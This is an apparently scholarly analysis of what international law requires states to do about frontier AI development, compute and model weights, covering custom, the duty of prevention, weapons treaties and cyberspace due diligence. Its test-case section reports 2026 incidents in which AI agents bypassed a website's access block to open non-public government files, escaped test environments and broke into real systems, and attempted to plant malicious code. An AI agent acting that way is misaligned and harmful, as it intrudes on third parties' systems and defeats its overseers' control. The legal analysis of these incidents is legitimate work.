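# Legal bases for international duties over frontier AI development and compute

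## What would an international duty over frontier AI be, and what would make it binding?

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their relations with one another. No treaty in force deals specifically with the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of developing them. Any duties that states already owe each other on the subject therefore come from older, more general rules, and if there are none, states would have to create them.

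A safety duty is a state's obligation to reduce the danger that frontier AI poses to others. It might require a government to warn other governments of a serious accident, to inspect the companies that build the models or, in the strictest case, to prevent some models from being built. Most of the work would fall on the state of origin, meaning the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the dangerous activity takes place.

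### Where binding rules come from

The world has no legislature, and Crawford, in *The sources of international law*, connects this decentralisation with how diffuse the law's sources are. Lawyers work from a list written for the UN's principal court, in Article 38 of its founding text, the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* (1945, copy from the Centre for International Law). The article directs judges to apply treaties, international custom and general principles of law. Earlier judgments and the writings of scholars are only "subsidiary means", used to help find out what the rules are.

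The simplest case is a treaty, which binds only the states that join it. A treaty on frontier AI would therefore leave developers in the main states of origin untouched if those states stayed out. A treaty can start with loosely specified obligations and leave the detail to later agreements called protocols. Villalobos and Maas examine this kind of treaty, called a framework convention, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*.

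Customary international law binds states even if they never signed a treaty. The International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies international law, set out a two-part test for recognising a customary rule in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). States must generally behave in a certain way, and they must do so out of a sense of legal right or obligation, which lawyers call opinio juris. For example, governments put out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but this practice is not a customary rule because nobody thinks the law requires it.

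The same test is hard to meet for AI. Suppose twenty governments begin testing frontier models before release. Their testing counts as practice, but it is not evidence of custom if they do it because voters want it or their own statutes require it. It becomes evidence when those governments, and the others in a position to react, treat the testing as required by international law. The practice must also be widespread, representative and consistent. It need not be old, although the United Nations commentary rules out "instant custom".

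Three further points in that commentary matter for a young technology that a few countries lead:

- The practice of "specially affected" states counts for more. For rules on navigation these are the coastal states and the states whose flags the ships fly. For frontier AI they would presumably include the states where the leading developers work. One could argue for the likely victims too, since the Commission warns that the term has nothing to do with a state's relative power.
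- Conduct that other states do not know about cannot help to form custom. A government that tests models in secret contributes nothing until the tests come to light.
- A state that objects to a rule while the rule is still forming, and keeps objecting openly, stays outside it. If enough states object, no rule forms.

So a leading AI state that dislikes an emerging custom has a way out, provided it speaks up early.

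A treaty may also write down an existing custom, consolidate an emerging one, or start a practice that states outside the treaty later accept as law. The Commission treats the last process as rare. A clause that appears in many treaties has not necessarily become custom, since states may have included it precisely because no general rule existed.

General principles, such as equity, are the weakest of the three sources. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice used equity to interpret obligations it had found elsewhere. It said that a related principle, under which states' responsibilities differ with their history and means, "does not establish new obligations". A general principle could likewise shape an AI duty that rests on a treaty or custom, but it probably could not by itself require a government to report a training run to its neighbours.

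### Resolutions, declarations and pledges

Much of what governments have produced on AI belongs to none of these sources. The advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that the International Court of Justice (1996) gave at the General Assembly's request shows why a UN resolution falls short. Some states argued that customary law already banned the use of nuclear weapons. They pointed out that no state had used them since 1945 and that a series of General Assembly resolutions, beginning in 1961, had affirmed that their use was illegal. Opposing states replied that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence, and that the occasion had fortunately not arisen.

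The Court found states too divided on the meaning of non-use to read an opinio juris into it. As for the resolutions, it held that such texts do not bind but can be evidence of a rule, depending on their content and on how states adopted them. Several of these had drawn substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions, and they fell short. Fifty years of consistent behaviour and thirty-five years of resolutions had not produced a specific ban. (The Security Council is an exception among UN bodies, because members have agreed in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions, but each of its five permanent members, the United States and China among them, can veto one.)

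Under the Commission's conclusions, summit declarations cannot create custom by themselves either, nor can any other act that states adopt at an intergovernmental conference, whatever its title. Villalobos and Maas accordingly class the declarations of the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul as soft law, along with the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. Even unanimous support does not make a text binding. As Figueroa (2025) recalls in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the recommendation remains non-binding. Such a text can later be useful evidence of custom if its wording is legal in character and governments explain their support in legal terms, but declarations of shared concern seldom meet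 these conditions.

Company pledges are even further from binding law. According to the United Nations commentary, corporate conduct does not count as practice for the purposes of customary international law, and it matters only so far as states endorse it or react to it. If a developer promises to halt training once a model shows some dangerous ability, the promise creates no obligation between states, however sincere it is. A government that writes the same promise into a statute does produce state practice, but opinio juris would still need proof.

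### From the state to the developer

Nearly all these rules are addressed to states. Only states may be parties to a case before the International Court of Justice, under Article 34 of its statute (Centre for International Law copy). Yet the most powerful AI models come almost exclusively from corporate laboratories, as Baker (2024) points out in *International law and advanced AI*. An international duty therefore binds the state, which then binds the developer through a statute, a licence or a regulator. A treaty could place obligations on companies directly, but Baker describes this as the less common approach, and even then states would probably have to enforce them.

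The law firm HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world* reads the climate opinion the same way: states meet their obligations by regulating private actors. Passing a law is not enough. In the United Nations text, the Court repeats an earlier judgment in asking states also to enforce the rules vigilantly and exercise administrative control. If a developer's model causes harm abroad, the legal question is what the government did or failed to do about that developer.

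Figueroa objects to this arrangement, arguing that international law places the burden on states while a handful of corporations hold the power, often with more resources than the countries in which they operate. This is a serious objection for countries where foreign companies only sell their products or hire data workers, but it has less force for the companies' home states. Frontier AI development is concentrated in a small number of countries, and the strongest of those can license or close a laboratory if they choose to. They may lack the will, and a duty under international law is one way to press them to act.

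### Effort, outcome and who may complain

An obligation of result requires a state to achieve an outcome, while an obligation of conduct requires it to make an effort. The Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to destroy existing stocks is an obligation of result, so a state that still has stocks after the deadline has failed to meet it, however hard it tried. Due diligence is a standard of conduct. In the climate opinion the Court, quoting its earlier judgment on genocide, described the obligation as one to "employ all means reasonably available" to prevent the harm. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances and the state's capabilities.

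If a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model from a company's servers, a state of origin under an obligation of result is in breach as soon as the copy leaves. Under an obligation of conduct, a breach depends on whether the government set security standards, checked that they were met, and acted on warnings. A government that did all this has complied, even though the model was stolen. States are more likely to accept an obligation of conduct because no government can guarantee that it will stop every spy. An obligation of result is better suited to a cap on training, because compliance depends only on whether a forbidden training run took place.

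Duties also differ in whom a state owes them to. If two governments agree to warn each other of AI accidents and one fails to do so, only the other has a legal complaint. An obligation erga omnes is owed to the international community as a whole, so any state may object to a breach, even one that has suffered no particular damage. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* reports that the Court put states' obligations to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions in this class, including the customary obligation to prevent significant cross-border harm. That finding does not directly decide anything about AI, but it shows that the Court will treat a duty of prevention as owed to the international community as a whole when what is at risk does not belong to any single state.

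A state with a right to complain may not get a hearing, because the Court can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, whether for that one case, in a treaty or by a general declaration. A duty can still bind a state even if no court has jurisdiction to decide whether the state has breached it.

### A ladder of safety duties

International duties over frontier AI could range from making a telephone call to obeying a prohibition. The table lists six, from lightest to heaviest. Model weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up a model. Compute is the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models.

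| Safety duty | What the state of origin would have to do | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Notify incidents | Tell other states promptly about a serious accident, a theft or a loss of control | Development, weights |
| Consult | Discuss a dangerous activity in good faith with the states it may affect | Development |
| Share safety information | Pass on test results, known dangers and methods of protection | Development |
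| Assess and supervise developers | Require risk assessments, inspect, and step in where necessary | Development, compute |
| Secure weights | Make developers protect models against theft and leaks | Weights |
| Limit training | Forbid training above an agreed threshold, or allow it only on conditions | Development, compute |

Notification, consultation and information-sharing require some openness from a government. Supervising developers and securing weights require it to regulate companies it may regard as national champions. A limit on training requires it to give up an activity it may think vital to its security. These duties run only roughly from least to most demanding. For example, giving a rival the test results of a model with military uses could harm a government more than passing a weak supervision law.

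Baker lists possible treaty rules at nearly every level: warning other states when a model reaches certain capabilities or a security incident occurs, notifying them before training begins so that they can discuss precautions, testing models against agreed safety metrics before release, and securing model weights. All of these rules would need a threshold, since smaller systems are unlikely to pose significant risks, and the parties would have to revise it as the technology advances. One possible measure is the number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOP). Baker also mentions a rule under which a training run would need prior approval from other states or a treaty body. This goes further than a limit on training because the state of origin would no longer make the decision itself. It would be a form of international control, in which an international body manages, licenses or inspects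 an activity.

### Development, compute and weights

In law, developing frontier AI resembles running a chemical plant. It takes place under some state's jurisdiction, and that state can license, inspect or forbid it. But development may be spread across several countries. Figueroa cites the scholar Chinmayi Arun on companies that have data labelled in one country, test algorithms in a second and deploy the products in many more. When engineers in one state direct a training run on machines in another, both states may have some claim to be the state of origin, and a duty imposed on only one of them leaves a gap.

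Compute is housed in data centres, each with an owner, an address and an electricity supply. The state where a data centre stands has authority over it, even if the customer renting the machines is foreign. According to Baker, chips suit regulation unusually well because governments can count them, track them and deny them to a buyer, and because few companies make them. A duty over compute is therefore comparatively easy to define and check. But the same territorial authority means that inspectors from another state or an international body may enter only with the host state's consent.

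Model weights are information, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. The developer usually keeps them as a trade secret, so national law protects them against theft and disclosure for as long as they stay secret. A duty to secure weights therefore serves the developer's commercial interest, but a duty to share safety information conflicts with it if that information would reveal how the model works. Once somebody has published the weights, no state can recall them. The state of origin has authority over the original file but not over copies on computers abroad. To keep weights under control, a duty has to apply before they are released or stolen. Notification afterwards cannot restore control, but it can help other states prepare.

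### What a state may permit

A state is free to act where no rule of international law applies. The International Court of Justice has said that the legality of weapons does not depend on specific authorisation, and that weapons are illegal only where states have prohibited them. The Court was discussing only weapons, so extending its reasoning to AI is an inference, but the test for custom supports it, since a customary rule does not exist unless someone can show a general practice that states accept as law. A government therefore needs no one's permission to let a company train a frontier model on its territory, and anyone who claims that it must restrain the company has to name the rule that requires this.

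That rule may be much older than the technology. In the same opinion, the Court agreed with the great majority of states that the law of armed conflict covers nuclear weapons, although most of that law's principles predate them. The Court based this conclusion on the law's humanitarian character, so the parallel with AI is incomplete. Still, a state could not reject a general duty merely because nobody had frontier models in mind when the duty took shape.

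Every duty in the table raises the questions of which principle, if any, can support it and whether it brings further obligations. A principle strong enough to make a government report an accident may be far too weak to make it stop a training run. States might also have to share the money, technology, access or knowledge that frontier AI yields, or place its development under international control, as they have agreed to do with the minerals of the deep seabed, which they treat as the common heritage of mankind.

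## Must a state prevent AI built on its territory from harming other states?

The duty of prevention requires a state to use due diligence to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states. The duty is customary law, so it binds the United States and China without a new treaty. Whether it covers frontier AI depends mostly on the kind of harm. If an AI system injured people or wrecked equipment abroad, the duty would probably apply. This is much less certain if the only harm were unauthorized access to files, corrupted data or lost money, and some governments deny that any binding rule covers computer networks.

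### Fumes, mines and a shared river

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged crops and timber in the US state of Washington. The United States complained to Canada, and the two governments agreed to arbitrate. In 1941 the tribunal held that a state may not let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Canada therefore had to make sure that the smelter stopped causing damage. The tribunal let the plant keep running under operating rules that it wrote.

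In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania kept a close watch on that coast, must have known of the minefield and gave no warning. The Court added that control over a territory does not by itself prove knowledge, but it does allow the injured state to rely on circumstantial evidence, since the direct proof usually lies where that state cannot search. A government harmed by a foreign AI system would be in much the same position, because the best evidence would be in the developer's logs.

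The duty took its modern form in Pulp Mills (2010), in which Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them. The Court called prevention a customary rule and held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border. It found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly before authorising the mills, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution.

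A government can thus breach the procedural part of the duty without causing any damage. The Court confirmed this in 2015, when it found that Costa Rica had built a road beside a border river without the required assessment, although Nicaragua had not shown significant harm. Coco and Dias (2024), in *‘Handle with Care’*, a study of due diligence and AI, argue that a state breaches the general duty of prevention only once harm occurs. But they treat the impact assessment as a specific result that the state must deliver. If the assessment requirement covers frontier models, a government could already be in breach for letting a developer go ahead without one.

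### What the duty asks of a government

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) states the duty most fully. The Commission wrote the articles in the form of a treaty, but states never adopted one. The General Assembly only "took note" of them, as the Commission's former rapporteur on the subject, Pemmaraju (2023), recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on them. The articles therefore bind states only where they restate customary international law. The International Court of Justice has supported the duties to prevent harm and assess risk, and in the Costa Rica case it also endorsed notification and consultation where an assessment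 confirms a risk. The case for treating the more detailed procedures as custom is weaker.

The articles can apply to AI even though they never mention it. The International Law Commission declined to attach a list of dangerous activities, partly because new technology would soon make any list out of date. It defined risk by combining the probability and size of the harm, so the articles cover activities with a high probability of causing significant harm and those with a low probability of causing disaster. The second category fits frontier AI well, since many of the gravest fears about it concern events that are unlikely in any given year. Risk is judged objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a developer's confidence in its own model does not determine whether the articles apply. An activity that was safe at the start may also come under the articles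 later, when scientists discover a weakness in it.

Under Article 6, a company planning a training run that meets this definition would need the state's permission before starting and again before any major change. The state would also have to require permission for any such activities already under way, and withdraw permission where necessary if an operator broke its terms. Article 7 requires the state to base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. The company would normally carry out the assessment, but the state is expected to designate an authority to evaluate it and to accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.

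If the assessment showed a risk of significant harm, Article 8 would require the government to notify the states likely to suffer it and send them the information behind the assessment. It would then have to wait up to six months for their answers before deciding. This procedure suits AI poorly because the Commission had in mind a factory with a few neighbours, whereas a widely available model could affect nearly every country. Six months is also a long time when developers release new models several times a year. The Commission foresaw that states might exchange information through an international organisation when a danger concerns many of them, but no organisation has that task for AI.

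The other states would have no veto. They could ask for consultations, in which both sides must look in good faith for acceptable precautions. If the talks failed, the state of origin could go ahead but would have to take their interests into account. Under Article 11, a state that has received no notice but has documented grounds for fearing significant harm can demand an explanation and then consultations. During these consultations, the state of origin must, on request, arrange feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period, which is the closest the articles come to a pause on training.

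The International Law Commission's draft articles on preventing transboundary harm would hardly support a permanent cap on AI training. Under Article 10, the states concerned weigh the danger against the activity's social, economic and technical advantages, and the Commission thought that precautions should not cost so much that the activity becomes unviable. The duty of prevention therefore supports supervision, assessment, notification and consultation. It could require a government to stop a particular training run that it cannot make acceptably safe, but it sets no general threshold above which all training must stop.

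### How much care is enough?

Where a private company carries out the activity, the International Law Commission limits the state's duty of due diligence to setting up a suitable regulatory framework and applying it. The standard is the care expected of a good government, and it is higher for more dangerous activities and for states with developed economies and capable institutions. A government must keep up with technical change and actively look for dangerous activities, so it cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody told its regulator what the company was building.

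A state also cannot excuse itself by arguing that its own law gave it no power to act. The Commission recalls the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, over a warship that a private British yard had built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected that this overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they are insufficient. The same reasoning would apply to a government that took no action on frontier developers because its legislature had passed no AI statute. In 1986, after an accident at a plant of the chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine, Switzerland similarly acknowledged a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

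In both precedents, the government's fault lay in its supervision, whoever caused the damage. But what counts as adequate supervision remains very open to argument. The Commission refers to accepted international standards, but few of those for frontier AI are specific enough to judge a regulator against.

### Secrets and model weights

Article 14 lets the state of origin withhold information vital to its national security, industrial secrets, and information about intellectual property. Model weights could qualify on all three grounds, since a government may also regard a developer's trade secret as a strategic asset. Other states therefore could not use the articles to demand a copy. This is probably also safer, since each additional copy could be stolen.

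The exception covers only disclosure, so a government that keeps the weights secret must still license the activity, have the risk assessed and supervise the company. It must also tell the other states as much as it can. The International Law Commission's examples are a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the harm they may face. If a model were unusually good at finding flaws in power-grid software, its home state could refuse to hand over the test records, which might serve as instructions for an attack, but it could not in good faith conceal the ability from other states.

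Much depends on that good faith, because almost everything another government would want to know about a frontier model is commercially sensitive, relevant to national security, or both. The Commission intended a narrow exception, but the articles let the state that holds the information decide first what to withhold, and a secretive government could reduce its notifications to a few uninformative sentences.

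Article 14 also doesn't require states to protect model weights against theft. It only permits secrecy, so a duty to protect the weights would have to come from the general duty of prevention.

### Harm through "physical consequences"

The articles apply only to activities that may cause harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission chose this limit to keep its subject manageable and to exclude the damage that one state's monetary or economic policy does to another. It explained that the harm must flow from a physical quality of the activity. The articles would therefore cover a data centre that polluted a border river with its cooling water, but they might not cover harm caused by a model trained there.

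Some AI accidents would still have physical results. If an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by operating software and websites) disabled a foreign hospital's power supply and patients died, the harm to persons would meet the definition in Article 2. A government could try to escape the duty by arguing that the deaths resulted from code and not from any physical quality of the computer. The wording allows that argument, but it is weak because it would treat a dam failure differently depending on whether a cracked wall or a faulty program released the water.

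The articles are harder to apply to misuse by people. The Commission gives the example of stockpiling weapons. Explosives may blow up by accident, and that risk is inherent in storing them. But stockpiling weapons does not entail that anyone will use them in war, so their use in war does not count as a consequence of the stockpiling. An agent that escapes its developer's control resembles the accidental explosion, while an attack that a terrorist plans using stolen model weights resembles the use of weapons in war. On this reading, the articles would cover loss of control more easily than misuse of a stolen model.

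In a June draft of the same commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) wrote that the harm must arise "in response to a natural law" and not from "an intervening policy decision". The final text omits both phrases, which makes it easier to argue that a human choice somewhere in the chain of causation does not automatically end the state's duty. The omission is only weak support for that argument, however, because the final text keeps the stockpile example and a thief's decision is not obviously a "policy decision" anyway.

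Coco and Dias reply that the physical limit applies only to the Commission's project, not to the customary rule behind it. Their distinction is sound, since a drafting committee may codify only part of a rule, but it does not show that the customary rule is broader. As evidence that it is, they cite cases in which states or judges dealt with lost revenue, anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. They also quote an earlier rapporteur of the Commission, who in 1983 denied intending to confine the topic to ecological questions.

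Coco and Dias draw a stronger conclusion than their evidence supports. Anxiety about a nuclear accident and the cost of moving people can both stem from a physical danger, so they do not show that states owe a duty where no such danger exists. The rapporteur refused to narrow the topic to one subcategory of the "physical uses of territory", which suggests that he still had physical uses in mind. Two treaties give Coco and Dias better support. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, requires members to stop electrical installations from disrupting those of other members, and a 1936 convention requires its parties to prevent broadcasts that incite war. These show that states can choose to accept duties over signals and information, but as treaty clauses they do not prove a general custom.

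### The dispute over cyberspace

Governments have argued over nearly the same question about computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means. The experts presented this as a voluntary norm, and states have disagreed ever since about whether it is also a legal obligation.

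Finland, France and the Netherlands describe due diligence in cyberspace as both a principle and an obligation. As evidence, Coco and Dias cite a Dutch ministerial letter from 2019, and Finland's national position and a French submission to the UN, both from 2020. New Zealand, however, said in its 2020 statement on international law in cyberspace that it was not yet convinced that a specific obligation had formed. The United Kingdom told a UN expert group in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish one. Israel's deputy attorney general similarly said in a 2020 speech that he saw voluntary cooperation but no widespread practice beyond it.

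The two camps disagree about who bears the burden of proof. The sceptics look for practice and opinio juris specific to cyberspace and do not find enough. The others start from a general duty that already binds every state and see no reason to exempt cyberspace. The second approach seems sounder in principle, because international courts have repeatedly applied general rules to technologies that appeared later, without requiring a separate custom for pulp mills, for example. But the sceptics' position has practical force, because states make custom, and a rule that a number of them openly reject is hard to enforce against them. The United Kingdom also has important frontier AI developers, so its practice may count for more than that of a state without them.

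Coco and Dias try to avoid this dispute. They argue that it matters little whether due diligence is a principle, an obligation or a standard, because a "patchwork" of separate duties already requires states to behave diligently, and together these duties cover AI. The table lists the main duties.

| Duty | What triggers it | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel principle | The state knows, or should know, that someone on its territory is violating another state's rights | A company's agent interferes with a foreign election authority |
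| No-harm principle (the duty of prevention) | An activity carries a risk of significant harm abroad | A robot under test in one state injures people in another |
| Duty to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict | Someone may use the technology in war | A developer sells a targeting system to a foreign army |
| Human rights duties | A third party may foreseeably violate the rights of people within the state's jurisdiction | An employer uses a biased system to reject job applicants |

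The Corfu Channel principle is the most useful for frontier AI because it does not depend on physical damage or a minimum level of harm. It does require that the act violate a right of the other state and that the territorial state knew or should have known of it. Coco and Dias argue that knowledge is easy to show because it is well known that AI systems fail in situations they were not trained for, so a state that permits their use in such situations should have known that harm could follow.

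This stretches the case rather far. Albania should have known of a particular minefield in a channel it was watching. A government that knows only that AI is unreliable knows much less. If general awareness were enough, every state with a software industry would always be on notice of every possible failure. The argument becomes much stronger once officials have heard that a specific type of failure has occurred.

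The other duties in the patchwork have limits too. The law of armed conflict has little bearing on a civilian accident in peacetime, and human rights duties protect people within a state's own jurisdiction more clearly than people abroad. Coco and Dias therefore show that AI does not operate in a legal vacuum, but the existing duties may not cover harm that is remote, non-physical and civilian. They wrote in 2021, with facial recognition and disinformation among their main examples. AI agents that enter foreign computer systems by themselves have since made the Corfu Channel principle more relevant than it seemed then.

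### Reaching development through compute

To meet the duty, a government needs a way to find out who is training dangerous models. In the abstract of *From Compute to Coercion* (2026), Julian Luo suggests that states could regulate the companies that rent out computing power, because they can identify their customers, preserve records, monitor certain uses and cut off access. Luo does not claim that international law binds these companies directly.

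The abstract is about "grey-zone" operations, hostile acts such as influence campaigns or cyber operations that stay below the level of armed force. The method would suit frontier training just as well. A provider could check who is behind an order for a very large number of chips, keep the records and report defined high-risk activity to a regulator. In serious cases it would suspend the customer. Luo would adjust these requirements to the severity and likelihood of the harm and to the provider's knowledge, control over the machines and leverage over the customer. Such a scheme would require little of a small hosting company and much more of the operator of a giant data centre.

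Article 6 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles obliges a state to find out whether dangerous activities are taking place on its territory, and Article 5 provides for suitable monitoring. The Commission treats territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction, so a state that merely hosts data centres could be a state of origin for a model that a foreign company trains there. Where two states have jurisdiction, the Commission expects each to comply and, when appropriate, to act jointly. This would help to close the gap that arises when engineers in one country direct machines in another.

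Customer checks can show a provider that someone is using a great deal of computing power, but not necessarily what the resulting model will be able to do. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to check it, so the state would have to supervise it directly. Once someone has copied a model's weights, running the model takes far less hardware than training it did, so a scheme based on detecting very large orders may miss the copy. Luo's abstract offers a way to carry out due diligence obligations "where applicable", but leaves open whether states owe them for a given kind of harm.

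### Weapons that a model might help to build

For biological and chemical weapons, duties of prevention are written into treaties and a Security Council resolution, so states do not need to rely on custom. Under Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, each party must take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the development, production and acquisition of these weapons on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party must prohibit people and companies from doing what the convention forbids states to do, and must back this with criminal law. Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires all UN members to enforce laws against any non-state actor that tries to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or that assists in doing so.

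None of these texts mentions AI, and a general-purpose model is not itself a weapon under any of them. The Biological Weapons Convention covers certain agents and toxins, along with equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. A model that can explain virology to students is not designed for that, even if a terrorist could also learn from it. A state therefore does not breach the convention merely by letting a company train such a model.

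The legal position changes when somebody uses the model to build a weapon. The user commits the forbidden act, and the state where this happens must have taken the necessary measures to prevent it. A criminal statute that takes effect only after the attack does not satisfy that duty. If models became a common source of help for people trying to build such weapons, it would be hard to argue that the necessary measures did not include safeguards on those models.

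The company's own legal position depends on what counts as assistance. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to assist "in any way" anyone engaged in a prohibited activity, and Article VII extends this prohibition to people and companies. It would cover a developer that knowingly helped a customer make a nerve agent. It is doubtful whether it would also cover a developer whose model answered a stranger's dangerous question without anyone at the company noticing. The convention does not define how much the helper must know, and national criminal laws usually require knowledge or intent. A company that had seen its model give such help in tests, and released it unchanged, would fall between these two cases.

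If the developer is in one country and the weapon-maker in another, the duty to prevent the weapon's development falls first on the weapon-maker's country. The developer's home state has a separate duty under Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention not to assist others in acquiring such weapons. The text mentions only assistance to states and international organisations, but the parties have declared at their review conferences that it covers any recipient whatsoever. Even so, the duty concerns assistance by the state itself, which does not include help from a company's chatbot.

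Resolution 1540 is a more promising basis for a duty to control model weights. It requires states to maintain effective controls, including export controls, over "related materials". The Council defined these to include technology that could be used to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers it or a state has put it on a national control list. A government that listed the weights of a model proven capable of helping to design or produce such weapons would therefore have an international duty to secure them and control their export, although the resolution does not oblige it to list them.

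The treaty bodies cannot fill this gap themselves. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, points out that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with 193 member states, has no power to make an AI company submit its test results or consult it before releasing a model. In March 2026 the organisation published a report on AI and the chemical weapons ban, and it wants developers to engage with it. Sofi would require developers to disclose weapons-related tests to an outside expert body. The home state already has the authority to order this, and Article VII gives it a reason to, but the existing treaties do not clearly require every member to do so.

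### A test case: the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI entered, without permission, an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent a question about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. When the site blocked some of the information, the agent bypassed the restriction and opened both public and non-public files. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

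The dates matter for the legal analysis, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives most of them. The breach happened on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, while reviewing its models' conduct after other incidents. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security, heard about the breach on 15 September. OpenAI said it spent the month between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

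If Australia sought to hold a state responsible, the United States would be the natural candidate for state of origin, because OpenAI is under US jurisdiction. If the machines running the agent were in a third country, that country might also have duties.

**Attribution.** International law treats a private company's conduct as a state's own only in limited situations. Under the Commission's separate articles on state responsibility, these are mainly when the company exercises governmental authority, when it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and when the state later adopts the conduct as its own. An internal product test fits none of these situations, and nothing that Australia or OpenAI disclosed in September suggests that Washington ordered it. A state does not control a particular operation merely by regulating the company or buying from it. So the United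 States could be responsible only for its own failure to prevent the breach.

A different incident that summer shows how much this step can matter. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the British government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 122 test sessions with live internet access, including an attempt to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Because a state body was running the agents, if another state had suffered a legal injury, it could have complained about Britain's own conduct without showing that Britain had failed to supervise a company.

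**Knowledge.** The dates that became public in September concern OpenAI and the Australian authorities. They do not show when the US government learned of the breach, or whether it did so before Australia. Without such evidence, Australia would find it difficult to prove that the US government had actual knowledge, so it would have to argue that the government should have known of the danger.

That argument is fairly weak for June, because the incidents that brought the problem to public attention were disclosed later. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent had left its test environment and broken into the developer platform Hugging Face and four other accounts, an intrusion that was reported to the FBI, according to Mondaq. Days later Anthropic disclosed that tests of its models, which were supposed to have no connection to the internet, had led to unauthorised access to the real systems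 of three organisations. Two of the three had noticed nothing until Anthropic called them. US officials might already have known in general terms that agents could misbehave, but after these disclosures they knew that models at two leading companies had broken into real systems during tests. The same lapse would therefore be much harder to excuse in October than in June.

The United States could have required developers to isolate such tests or supervise them closely, to stop an agent that tried to get past an access barrier, and to report any intrusion to a government office within days. That office could have alerted Canberra through diplomatic channels or cyber security contacts. A prompt reporting rule would not have prevented the breach, but Australia would have learned of it less than a month after OpenAI did. After the *Alabama* arbitration, the United States could not rely on the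 lack of a statute as a complete defence. But Australia would still have to show that a good government would have adopted such rules by June 2026, when few governments had them.

The 2001 articles require **significant harm**, meaning harm that is more than detectable and has a real, measurable effect on something like health, industry or property. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, weakened the claim by calling the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said that the information consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. The cost of a forensic investigation is measurable but probably too small, and there were no physical consequences.

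Australia would do better to rely on the Corfu Channel principle, which has no such threshold. It would then have to name the right that the agent violated, most obviously its sovereignty over government systems on its own soil. States also disagree about whether unauthorised entry into such a system violates sovereignty. Some say it does, while the United Kingdom has denied that sovereignty is a separate rule that cyber operations can break. Australia would still have to prove that the United States knew or should have known of the agent's conduct.

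On the public facts, the United States probably did not breach the duty of prevention, and the press coverage does not show Australia alleging that it did. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and described the breach in a speech at the UN. By late September his government had opened a forensic investigation and set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone had broken Australian law and whether that law was still adequate. Australia thus treated the matter as one between a government and a company. If it believed that the United States owed it a duty to supervise OpenAI, saying so would have been evidence of opinio juris. Because Australia complained only to the company, its response did not change the customary rule.

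## Do scientific uncertainty and the right to life oblige states to regulate frontier AI?

Unlike the Medicare breach, the gravest harms feared from frontier AI have not happened, and experts disagree about whether they ever will. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the right to life and the precautionary principle require states to regulate the technology despite this uncertainty. The precautionary principle holds that a government should not wait for scientific proof before acting against a grave danger.

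The argument that scientific uncertainty and the right to life oblige states to regulate frontier AI is partly right. Human rights law probably obliges a state to assess and supervise AI developers once their work poses a foreseeable threat to life. But precaution is a weaker basis for this duty than the argument's proponents claim, and the bodies that could enforce it have little power over the United States and China.

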